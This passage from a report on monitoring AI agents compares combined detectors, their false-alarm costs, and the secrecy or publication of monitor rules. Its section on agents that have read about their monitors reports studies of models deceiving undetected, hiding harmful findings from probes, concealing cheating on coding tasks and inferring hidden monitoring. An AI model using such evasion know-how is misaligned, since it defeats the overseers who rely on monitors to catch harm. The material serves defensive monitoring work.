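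The 2009 study also shows that variety can't make up for poor quality. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six worst engines, 14 stayed in the worst group for missed malware, and the other still missed 9%. By contrast, pairing a weak engine with a strong one always gave a reasonable result, and a perfect one in 11 of 84 cases.

Combining language-model monitors may help less than combining these antivirus engines did, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, whereas antivirus companies wrote their own signatures. But a deployer can combine kinds of detector that differ more than two antivirus engines do, such as a probe and a set of written rules.

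### What a second monitor costs in false alarms

The antivirus figures count a file as caught if any engine flags it. A deployer that applies the same rule to its monitors also gets every monitor's false alarms. This example again uses 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful, and two monitors that each miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It assumes that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

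| Rule for raising an alert | Independent errors: caught / false alarms | r = 0.5: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 90 / 100,000 | 90 / 100,000 |
| Either monitor flags | 99 / 199,000 | 94.5 / 149,500 |
| Both monitors flag | 81 / 1,000 | 85.5 / 50,500 |

If an alert from either monitor counts, each extra harmful case caught comes with 11,000 extra false alarms, at either level of correlation. At five minutes per alert, that is about 900 hours of review. This might be worthwhile if the case is an attempt to steal a bank's customer records, but probably not if it is a badly named file.

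A deployer with few reviewers may do better by requiring both monitors to agree. If their errors are independent, this loses 9 of the 90 catches and removes 99% of the false alarms. Correlated errors take away much of this benefit, because the second monitor repeats half of the first one's mistakes. Auto mode's second stage has the same purpose, but it reuses the same model.

Oberheide and colleagues tested intermediate rules by varying how many engines had to agree to flag a file. They used 12 harmless files that at least one engine had wrongly flagged, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools.

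| Engines that must agree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless files still flagged, of 12 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Malware caught | 97.7% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

Requiring four of the ten engines to agree removed every false alarm and lowered detection by less than four percentage points. This is encouraging, but the 12 files were chosen because they caused trouble, so they can't show how often false alarms happen in normal use. The rule also requires ten engines, and running ten language-model monitors on every action would be expensive.

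Two detectors can also disagree so much that their combination is hard to use. *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems* (Asad and Gashi, 2022) compares Snort and Suricata on 14 days of a London university's network traffic from 2017. On 1 August, Snort alone flagged 1,012,895 connections, Suricata alone flagged 777,204, and both flagged 53. The other days were similar. The two systems also had lists of suspicious internet addresses, and only about 2% of the addresses were on both systems' lists.

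Asad and Gashi had no labels showing which connections were malicious, so the two systems may have caught different attacks or raised different false alarms. With well over a million alerts a day, most were probably not worth investigating. Running both systems would have flagged 77% more connections on 1 August than running Snort alone. Asad and Gashi suggest that a deployer that can run only one engine combine both sets of rules in it, after tuning them to the organisation.

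### When sharing a good detector is better

When firms share a detector, one victim's experience can protect the others. If the attack reaches one of the 100 firms each day, and the vendor uses the first victims' reports to send everyone a fix after five days, a miss by the shared monitor harms 5 firms instead of 100. The monitor misses the attack 10% of the time, so the expected number of victims is 0.5. It would still be 10 with separate monitors whose makers learn nothing from one another.

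This advantage depends on how fast the attack spreads. If it reaches all 100 firms within an hour, the fix comes too late for everyone. It also depends on the first victims noticing the attack, which is hard when an agent quietly copies data. Real fixes can take much longer than five days. Oberheide and colleagues found that McAfee's signatures arrived an average of 48 days after a malicious file first appeared, counting only files that McAfee eventually detected. Even with that delay, the expected number of victims in the example would be 4.8, about half the number with separate monitors.

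A large supplier can also spread its costs over many customers, so it can build a better detector than most of them could. Suppose the firms' own monitors would each miss 20% of attacks, while a shared one would miss 5%. The firms would expect 20 misses with their own monitors and 5 with the shared one, although the shared one would still have a 5% chance of failing everywhere at once. Under the earlier cost assumptions, where victims beyond the first 20 lose five times as much, the expected loss is about $26 million with separate monitors and $21 million with the shared one. In this example, sharing is cheaper as long as the shared monitor misses less than about 6% of attacks.

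A similar test applies when a firm chooses between one good monitor and two mediocre ones. Two monitors that each miss 10% will together miss more than a single monitor that misses 5% if the correlation between their misses is above 0.44. In the antivirus results, the worst combination of three engines caught 69% of the newest malware, while the best single engine caught 79%. The best combination of three caught 94%. A firm that can afford several detectors should therefore first check that each is good, then look for differences among the good ones.

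Firms can also share what they learn without sharing a detector. VirusTotal does this for malware by passing submitted files to all the competing antivirus companies, which write their own signatures. Bishop and colleagues note that this improves detection across the companies' engines. It presumably also makes the engines more alike, but each company still decides how to recognise a file and when to release an update, so a mistake like CrowdStrike's would reach only one company's customers. Firms that run agents could likewise share synthetic versions of the attacks they have suffered, without sharing their private logs.

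## Public and secret rules: what an adversary gains from knowing the monitor

When firms share detectors, rules or examples of attacks, attackers can obtain them more easily. Adversarial knowledge is what an attacker, or the watched agent itself, knows about how a monitor works. This knowledge can be partial, and a supplier that reveals one kind can often keep another secret.

### From knowing that a monitor exists to owning a copy

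| What the adversary knows | In-house | Vendor-supplied | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Easy to guess | The product is public, but its customers may not be | The project is public, but its users may not be |
| What it covers | Secret unless the company publishes it | Known to the deployer and perhaps the vendor | Known to the deployer |
| Its rules | Secret unless someone publishes or leaks them | Customers can often read some of them | Public if the release includes them, apart from the deployer's changes |
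| Its exact model | Secret unless the company names it | Often in the vendor's documentation | Public if the release names or includes it |
| How a copy responds to tests | Insiders only | Any customer | Anyone |

An attacker can buy a vendor's product, so it is less secret than its closed code suggests. The vendor can check who its customers are, but not every person who works for them. In-house monitors can have the same problem. For example, auto mode watches the agents of Anthropic's own engineers, but anyone who subscribes to Claude Code can use it too.

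An adversary with a private copy of the monitor can fail repeatedly without alerting the staff. If each failure against the live monitor has a 50% chance of alerting them, ten failures go unnoticed only about once in 1,000 times. However, the copy lacks the deployer's threshold, local rules and coverage, so results on it may not carry over to the live monitor.

### Uber's informed attackers

Uber has compared some of these degrees directly. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Uber runs on agents that talk to customers. A language model compares each customer's message, and each final reply, with written lists of what the agent should and shouldn't handle. The monitor doesn't inspect the actions in between, so it does less than monitors for coding agents.

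The team used six language models as attackers and gave them different amounts of information about the monitor: its general design, its exact model and prompt structure, or its exact list of allowed requests. Attackers that failed could try again. The list of allowed requests helped them most. Knowing the exact model gave no extra help to attackers that already knew there was a guardrail. The monitor still blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable attacker when it had the list, and at least 90% in every other case.

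These rates probably overstate how well the monitor works, because the attacking models had safety training and refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks. A determined person would have written them. The comparison between kinds of knowledge is more useful than the rates, and it suggests that a deployer should worry more about leaking the monitor's rules than about revealing which model it uses.

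Uber released its benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages, along with the lists of allowed and blocked requests for four test agents. It withheld the exact prompt it uses in production, citing security risks and proprietary details. The released lists describe made-up assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel, so they reveal little about Uber's own agents. Other researchers can use them to build a similar monitor and compare results, but they can't check Uber's report that the live system wrongly allows fewer than 2% of the interactions it should block.

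It's hard to say how much security withholding the prompt provides, because Pal and colleagues gave some attackers its structure but apparently not its full wording. They withheld it for both security and commercial reasons. For security, Uber should plan to replace the prompt if it leaks, but a replacement wouldn't restore a commercial secret that a competitor has already read.

### Why a detector has no key

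In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out principles for military ciphers, one of which became a foundation of computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, render it roughly as saying that a system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Designers should therefore assume that the enemy knows how the system works.

A cipher can meet this standard because its secret, a randomly chosen number called the key, is separate from its design. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner picks another one and the cipher works as well as before.

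A monitor's rules have to describe the harm it is meant to detect, so a bank can't replace its rule against sending customer records to strangers with a randomly chosen one. An attacker who reads the rule learns what the monitor looks for, and the bank can't make that knowledge useless by changing a number.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still a good test of how far a deployer relies on secrecy. If a leak of the monitor's rules would leave a bank's records unprotected, the bank needs another safeguard, such as removing the agent's permission to delete them.

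### Secrets that a deployer can change

Of the parts of a monitoring system that can partly serve as a key, random sampling comes closest. Suppose a bank picks 5% of sessions at random for thorough review after they end, and the reviewers recognise 80% of harmful ones. Each harmful session then has a 4% chance of discovery, and an agent that misbehaves in 50 sessions has about an 87% chance of being caught at least once, if the errors are independent. The bank could safely publish the 5% figure, because nobody can tell in advance which sessions it will pick. But a single disastrous session would go undetected 96% of the time, and a review after it ends would come too late to stop it.

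A secret threshold is much weaker because it has few possible values. Apollo's Watcher, for example, lets customers choose from only six severity scores at which to start blocking.

Private rules work better when the deployer can replace them easily. For example, a bank could plant a fake customer record that no honest task requires and raise an alert whenever an agent opens it. If the record's location leaks, the bank can plant another. But outsiders check private rules less, so a mistake in one may last for years.

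A deployer could also rewrite a language-model monitor's instructions every week. Rewriting them takes almost no effort, but it helps only if it changes which attacks the monitor misses, and the same model may keep misclassifying the same cases. The deployer also has to test each new version in case it misses attacks that the old one caught.

Delaying the release of rules doesn't keep them secret from attackers who can pay for early access. Snort withholds its newest rules from free users for 30 days, but an attacker can buy a subscription.

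### Anderson's equivalence argument

People who favour open software say that more readers will find more flaws, and people who favour closed software reply that attackers will be among the readers. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that the two effects cancel out under a standard model of how testing improves software. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts with a large program that has many bugs. Let rᵢ be the small probability that a random test triggers bug i. After t tests, the chance that nobody has found that bug is about e^(−rᵢt). Each bug that remains adds rᵢ to the chance that the next test fails, so the expected chance of failure is

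E = Σ rᵢe^(−rᵢt) ≈ K/t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with. The sum is close to K/t over a wide range because testing has already removed most bugs with rᵢ far above 1/t, while those far below 1/t rarely cause a failure. Ten times as much testing therefore makes failures about ten times rarer.

Now suppose that closing the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t tests do only as much good as t/λ tests with the source, so someone who could read the code would face a failure chance of λK/t. But attackers can't read it either, and each of their tests is worth only 1/λ as much. Their chance of success per test is

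(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

In this model, an attacker without the source needs as long to find a flaw in closed code as in open code. For example, if K = 1 and the defenders test open code for 10,000 hours at one test an hour, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If the code is closed and λ = 5, the defenders' testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with the source. An attacker with the source would then need 2,000 hours, and one without it would need five times as long, or 10,000 hours.

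The cancellation works only if attackers and defenders have the same handicap. A company testing its own in-house monitor can read everything, while outside attackers can't, so the attackers' chance of success per test falls to K/(λt). Anderson finds that for commercial software this advantage soon disappears, because tens of thousands of outside users, who also lack the source, end up doing most of the testing. An in-house monitor has no such users, so its owner may keep the advantage.

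Openness has to bring in enough extra testing to make up for that. If openness multiplies the defenders' testing by m, attackers face K/(mt), which is better for the defenders than secrecy only when m is larger than λ. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. A guard model that hundreds of firms test could easily exceed that range, but a project with two users probably wouldn't. The value of λ for agent monitors could be quite different, especially if Uber's attackers are typical and knowing the rules helps attackers far more than knowing the model's name.

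### Where detectors break the assumptions

The model assumes that bugs are independent and numerous enough for statistics to work, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one permanently as soon as it is found. For a detector, the equivalent of a bug is a kind of harmful action that it misses.

The assumption about immediate fixes fits detectors least well. Fixing an ordinary bug usually does honest users no harm, but fixing a missed attack often means flagging more actions, some of them harmless. If a rule misses thefts that look exactly like routine reports, publishing that fact helps thieves immediately but helps defenders only when someone finds a fix that doesn't also block the reports. Fixes also don't always last, as when the antivirus engines lost old detections.

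A detector's misses also tend to be related, so finding one can lead to others, which can hurt a system that has relied on obscurity. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for some 20 years with little attention from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had protected the processors for years, but it had also kept away people who might have found the flaws while there was time for a redesign. Related flaws can help defenders too, since one improvement may remove a whole group of them.

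Attackers concentrate on systems they have a reason to break. In the early 1990s Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people with such a motive. A company that tests its monitor only with its own staff may therefore have tested it less effectively than the hours spent would suggest.

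Rare flaws favour attackers whether the code is open or closed. In an extreme example from the 2002 paper, a system has a million bugs, each appearing once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found that bug first. If a monitor has a huge number of rare blind spots, publishing or hiding its rules will do little to change the attacker's advantage.

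### What computer security learned about secrecy

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives the system's owner a false sense of security. They also argue that secrecy tends to weaken systems over time, since it discourages the outside checking that finds mistakes.

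They suggest that AI builders adopt the security field's practice of publishing a threat model, which sets out the attacks a system should resist and those it doesn't address. Uber's paper does this by stating that its results don't establish protection against attacks spread over several messages or against unauthorised actions by the agent. A deployer needs to know about these gaps before relying on the monitor, though an attacker could read about them too.

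Security researchers have reduced this problem with staged disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. The practice took decades to establish, and makers sometimes responded to early reports with legal threats. Hall and colleagues warn against copying the process unchanged, because a flaw in an AI model can come from its training data, which may involve many more people than the model's maker.

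They also point out that publishing the measures an AI system optimises makes them easier to game, so full disclosure can make the system less useful. They think this problem has no good parallel in security, but antivirus software and intrusion detection seem closer parallels than they allow. Attackers in both fields can study the detectors and adapt to them, and defenders still publish many intrusion rules because other defenders need them.

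### Hiding whether a defence exists

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured what an attacker on image recognition models gains from a very small piece of knowledge. The attacker uses adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause a model to misidentify them. The study ran nine attacks with 92 undefended models and 89 that had defences against such images. The attacker had no access to the target, so it prepared its images on another model, called a surrogate, and could choose a defended or an undefended one.

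On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the targets misidentified the following shares of images under attack, averaged over the nine attacks:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% |

Attackers did best when their surrogate matched the target, so a defender could benefit from hiding which kind of model it used. Fenaux and colleagues measured this benefit by comparing a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. The attacker gained an average of 0.46 percentage points from seeing the choice on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, a larger set of images. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, seeing the defender's choice added nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

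The table helps explain why keeping the defence secret helped so little. A defended target does better in both rows, so a sensible attacker will assume that the target has a defence without being told. An attacker would probably also assume that a large bank has a monitor. The study didn't give attackers a defence's rules or a copy to test, so it can't show how much either would help them.

### Facebook publishes its rulebook

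Facebook kept some of its content moderation rules secret but later gave this up. In May 2017, Monika Bickert, who ran the company's policy team, explained in *Facebook's Community Standards* that Facebook published its general standards but held back some details so as not to encourage workarounds. According to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), *The Guardian* published leaked documents in 2017 that appeared to be the internal rules. Thousands of reviewers needed those rules to do their jobs, which made a leak hard to prevent.

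Facebook published the guidelines itself in April 2018. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, says the company wanted to help people understand where it draws the line and to let experts and others suggest improvements. The public text closely matched the one reviewers used. The announcement didn't discuss gaming, although that had been the reason for secrecy a year before. Haridasani, in *Facebook wants to be more transparent with its content policy*, reports that Facebook also wanted to regain public trust after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and several disputed removals.

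There is little evidence on whether Facebook's publication of its rules led to more gaming. A simple comparison of rule-breaking before and after April 2018 would not settle the question, because Facebook had increased its number of reviewers by more than 40% in a year and was introducing appeals at the same time. People who wanted to exploit the rules could also have already read the leaked ones.

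The evidence that publication improved the rules is also weak. Fox News, citing Reuters, reports that Bickert led a meeting every two weeks to consider changes and that more than 100 outside organisations gave advice. But Facebook had been consulting experts before publication, so publication can't explain all the later improvements.

Facebook also kept some discretion. It told Congress in July 2018 that in some cases, with additional context, it follows the spirit of a policy over its letter (Facebook, 2018). This makes the rules harder to game, because someone who stays just inside the wording can still be found in violation. It also makes decisions less predictable for honest users. A deployer can do something similar by telling a language-model monitor what each rule is for.

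Facebook published the rulebook for its human reviewers, but the announcement didn't include the software that found posts for them to review. A company that monitors agents could likewise publish what it treats as harmful and keep its prompts and thresholds private. Engineers would then know what their agents may do, and outsiders could object to a bad rule. Uber's results suggest that publishing the rules would still help attackers somewhat, since the list of allowed requests was the most useful thing attackers received.

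### Agents that have read about their monitors

The adversary can also be the watched agent, which raises a problem that antivirus companies never had. Developers train models on public text, which may include papers, code and news articles about monitors. An agent could therefore already know about its monitor when it starts work.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested this by training models on synthetic documents saying that a monitor reads their reasoning. On a deception task, the share of cases in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b deceived without detection rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. The effect was weaker on a harder task that involved stealing login details, where the models relied more on their written reasoning. Training on a concentrated set of documents also affects a model much more than a few articles scattered through a developer's training data, so ordinary publication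 probably has a smaller effect.

Probes seem harder for a model to evade than monitors that read its reasoning. *Out of Context Obfuscation* describes models trained to hide harmful drug findings in clinical reports. Researchers then taught them facts about an invented monitoring system that included a lie-detecting probe. The models evaded the probe only when they had learned a specific way to do it and had a strong incentive. A builder can therefore probably say in public that it uses probes, but should be much more careful about revealing details of a weakness it hasn't fixed.

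It may be impossible to hide a monitor's existence from an agent that it blocks. *Noticing the Watcher* gave agents an ordinary task and a concealed side task, and led them to believe that their reasoning was private. It reports that agents can work out from being blocked that something is reading their reasoning.

A developer can leave documents about its monitors out of the training data, but a vendor or an open-source project can't control what other companies train on, and an open project's rules are public by design. Even a developer's filter can't stop an agent with internet access from looking things up while it works, as the agents in the July break-in did.

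Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reproduced the loss of monitorability caused by training on documents about a monitor, then recovered much of it with further training. Their method has a model write several pieces of reasoning, each with an answer, for the same question. It rewards a piece of reasoning for making its own answer more likely than the other pieces do. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group, the reasoning evidently carries information about the answer, and the reward is positive. If both probabilities are 0.8, the reward is zero. A second rule penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

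The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't show the model which monitor to evade. In a separate test, Anwar and colleagues used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. After the repair, the model cheated in 27% of cases, down from 86%, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 37% of the cheating, up from 1.4%. Only someone who can retrain the agent can use the method, so a deployer that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer.

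### Whether to publish coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI's report that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic led to a short public exchange about this risk. A reader on an online forum questioned whether the company should publish the figure, fearing that such figures could help future models that are aware of the monitoring, can pursue long-term aims and are trying to avoid detection. The reader also saw the opposite argument, that a sufficiently capable model might assume everything is monitored, in which case publication would do little harm.

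The author, who worked on the monitor at OpenAI, replied that other AI companies seemed to be doing worse on resources, coverage and capability, and that on balance it was more important to try to make monitoring an industry norm. The author was accepting that publication may carry some risk but judging the benefit to be larger. Neither of them had a way to measure the risk or the benefit.

The risk depends on what a company publishes about its monitoring coverage. An agent trying to avoid detection would gain little from knowing that coverage is 99.9%, since it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unwatched if the gaps are random. It would gain far more from a description of the gaps. A company can therefore publish the rate, share details of open gaps only with its auditors, and describe each gap publicly once it is closed. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of condensed sessions became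 public after the company had fixed it.

Publication also led to useful scrutiny. Another reader asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, and the author said that such testing was now a high priority. When the two outside researchers later estimated coverage themselves, readers could compare their estimates with an official figure.

Later in 2026, GovAI could still name only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had published anything of the kind, so the hoped-for norm had not spread far. A company with 60% coverage has a reason not to publish the figure, so voluntary disclosure will tend to come from the companies with the best figures unless customers or regulators ask the others.

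## Dividing the work between in-house teams, vendors and open projects

A model's developer has the advantage of access to its internals, while a vendor with many customers can spread the cost of maintenance across them. A deployer might avoid choosing between the two by taking each part of its monitoring system from whoever supplies that part best.

Dividing the work makes sense only if different suppliers are best at different parts, and if the deployer gains more from the better parts than it loses in connecting them. If one company made the best log, the best detector and the best review desk, a deployer would gain nothing by splitting the work.

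| Part | Supplier the arguments favour | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Log format | An open project, with the deployer keeping the log | A common format may leave out what a particular monitor needs |
| Detector | The developer for its own agents, and a vendor or the agent's developer for most deployers | A developer may benefit from missing its own agents' failures |
| Rules | A vendor or open project for general rules, the deployer for local ones | Nobody may maintain the rules in between |
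| Review | The deployer's staff | Few deployers can staff a desk day and night |
| Response | The deployer, using a block in the agent's software | Managers may not want to stop profitable work |
| Testing | Someone who sells neither the agent nor the monitor | Outsiders need access that only the deployer or supplier can give |

### A common log format

The log is the best candidate for an open standard because every other part depends on it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, July 2026) proposes a shared format for agents' traces that would record which model the software called, which tools the agent used and what data it accessed. The format would also include privacy rules from the start, covering what the software logs, who can read it and how long the deployer keeps it.

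A common format reduces the number of adapters engineers have to build. If three agents each have their own format, connecting them to four detectors takes 12 adapters. With a common format, each agent and each detector needs only one, for a total of seven.

Much of such a format already exists in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that produced the response and the session that a message belongs to. It also has standard labels for starting an agent and running a tool, and an identifier for data sources. Its list of agent fields has none for who may read a record or when to delete it, so it covers only part of what Srikumar and Nguyen want.

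Several popular coding agents can export records in this standard's format. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, although Claude Code's support for full traces is still in beta. The standard leaves out prompts and the details of tool requests by default, because they can contain sensitive data. A log with the default settings might show that an agent ran a tool for two seconds, but not that the tool deleted a shared branch. A deployer that wants to detect harm has to turn on recording of this content and protect any passwords and customer records that end up in the log.

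The standard is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Field names may still change, and two products advertised as supporting the standard may record the same session differently. Deployers should compare the products' actual output before relying on either.

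Even so, a common format makes a detector much easier to replace. If a vendor doubles its price, a deployer that has kept three months of sessions can run them through a rival's detector, add some planted cases, compare what each detector flags and choose a threshold before switching. Red Hat, which sells software for running agents, argues that organisations should keep the audit trail on infrastructure they control and not in a third party's logs. This advice is sound, though Red Hat has a commercial interest in it. When WhyLabs' hosted service closed, customers had 45 days to move, and those who already held their own logs would have had less to do.

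A common format helps less with monitors that block actions. OpenTelemetry reports what an agent does but doesn't pause an action while a monitor checks it, so a blocking monitor still needs hooks in each agent. OpenTelemetry's agent fields also don't include the model's activations, so a probe still depends on access from whoever runs the model.

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that logging every model call and reasoning step would be impractically expensive. They point to network security, where firms learned to sample traffic, for instance by logging one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for measuring traffic, but it would miss a single harmful action 99.9% of the time. A deployer would do better to record every action and save money by storing less of the surrounding text, such as long files the agent read.

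### Detectors and rules

Developers have the strongest case for building detectors for their own agents, because they can use probes and the agents' full reasoning. Most other deployers can't match the engineering that goes into a good detector. In the best case, Apollo Research's research agenda would teach it how to spend $10 million to $100 million on extremely good monitors for coding agents. That range is a goal rather than an actual price, but a vendor could spread such a sum over its customers.

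Running a detector has become much cheaper, at least for one well-known system. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers detect policy violations in a model's output. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing they need from 23% to about 1%, by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that the check flags. The extra cost of such a system is

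a + f × b

The total cost is a + fb, where a is the cost of the light check, b is the cost of the full analysis, and f is the share of traffic that gets both. With invented inputs of 0.5% for a, 23% for b and 2% for f, the total is 0.96%. The total depends heavily on f, and would rise to 5.1% if f were 20%.

The light check also limits what the whole system can catch, because anything it lets through never reaches the full analysis. The classifiers classify text, so the saving may be smaller for a monitor that has to follow an agent through a long session. Where there is a saving, a deployer could spend some of it on a second detector of a different kind, which would catch some of what the first one misses.

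The main objection to using the developer's detector is the developer's conflict of interest. Most deployers should keep the detector but have someone else test it, since replacing it could mean losing access to the model's reasoning and internals that made it good.

Rules are easier to divide between vendor and deployer. A vendor that sees many attacks should write the general rules, as Cisco does for Snort's subscribers, and the deployer should write those that depend on its own servers, staff and customers. Problems arise when the two overlap. Suppose a vendor's rule blocks uploads to unknown addresses, and a bank adds an exception for a partner's server. If the partner later gives up that address and a stranger takes it over, the exception still allows uploads to it. The vendor doesn't know about the exception, and the bank may have forgotten it. Each local exception needs an owner and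 an expiry date. The deployer should also keep its rules in a separate file so that the vendor's updates don't overwrite them.

### Shared tools in content moderation

Online platforms have recently begun to share safety software in this way. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. François writes in *Launching ROOST* that it began with $28 million in funding. The founding partners include Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, and philanthropies such as the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. François says Discord's interest came partly from losing access to Smyte, an anti-abuse service that Twitter bought in 2018 and closed to other companies.

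ROOST supplies three of the parts that a moderation system needs:

- Osprey is a rules engine that detects abuse as it happens. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users.
- Coop is a console where people review flagged posts and accounts. Version 1.0 came out in June 2026, and the small team at Kyodo uses it.
- The Model Community collects open safety models, including ones from OpenAI, Mistral and Roblox.

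Each platform still writes its own rules, so rivals can evidently share detection software without agreeing on what to remove. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that on Bluesky, Osprey processes more than 45 million events a day and takes over 100,000 enforcement actions under rules that Bluesky's safety team wrote.

These numbers are evidence that people use the tools, but they don't show how often the tools are right. ROOST didn't announce independent research on the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material until November 2026. Open code also didn't make each platform's setup easy to see. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that investigators had to read the source code to find out which rules their own copy was using, a problem that helped shape the new release.

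Agent monitoring could use the same kind of organisation, especially for the review console, which small deployers are unlikely to build well. Sharing the tool that blocks harmful actions is riskier, because a deployer may be unable to recover a database that an agent deleted, whereas a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake and can usually take down a harmful one later. OpenAI and Google also sell agents, so a similar project for monitors would need funders who don't.

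### Who reads the alerts and who can stop the agent

The deployer's own staff should make the final judgment on serious alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of an agent that flags a possible compliance problem with a new bank client. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as experience reviewing alerts.

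Staffing is the main obstacle. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. The work is also tiring, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. A vendor can share one night desk among many customers, so it makes sense for the vendor to sort alerts at night and wake one of the deployer's staff for the most serious ones. The vendor will need written instructions on which alerts qualify.

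The deployer should also decide when to stop an agent and when to restart it, because the deployer bears the consequences of both. But the block that stops the agent has to run in the agent's software, which the developer usually supplies. A product manager with a deadline may also be reluctant to use the block. Automatic blocks for a short list of severe actions reduce that problem, provided the manager can't switch them off.

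A deployer can test its monitor by planting harmful cases itself, but it should give the job to people who didn't choose or configure the monitor. Outside testers can also improve an in-house monitor. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic implemented the outside testers' recommendations.

### What the law leaves with the deployer

A deployer can't hand over all of the responsibility, however it divides the work. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The duties that matter most for monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit.

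| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents |

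These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets a date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A system in lawful use before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the model behind an agent might count as such a change.

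A vendor can agree by contract to run the detector, keep the logs, report a serious incident to the deployer within an hour and pay for losses that its mistakes cause. The deployer still owes the duties in Article 26 to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, so they can hire help, but they must make sure that the people in charge have the training and authority they need. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. If a vendor waits a day before passing on an alert, the deployer has a day less to act.

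The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control. A deployer could therefore reduce its legal burden by leaving the logs with a vendor, but it might then be unable to show what its agent did or why its staff allowed it.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a clause that makes voluntary model contract terms available free of charge. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from the requirement to reach a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider that builds an open monitor into its system may therefore have no supplier bound by any terms, and should plan to do the work itself or pay someone else to do it.

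### A frontier developer and its research agents

A frontier developer should build most of its own monitor, because it has the model's activations and full reasoning, its research is too sensitive to send to a vendor, and it can afford the engineers. The monitor should cover training runs and evaluations as well as everyday coding, because some of a developer's own agents can have weaker protection than its customers' agents. Anthropic says that in several incidents where Claude misbehaved during cybersecurity exercises, Claude was running without a layer of defence that the company ships with its production models.

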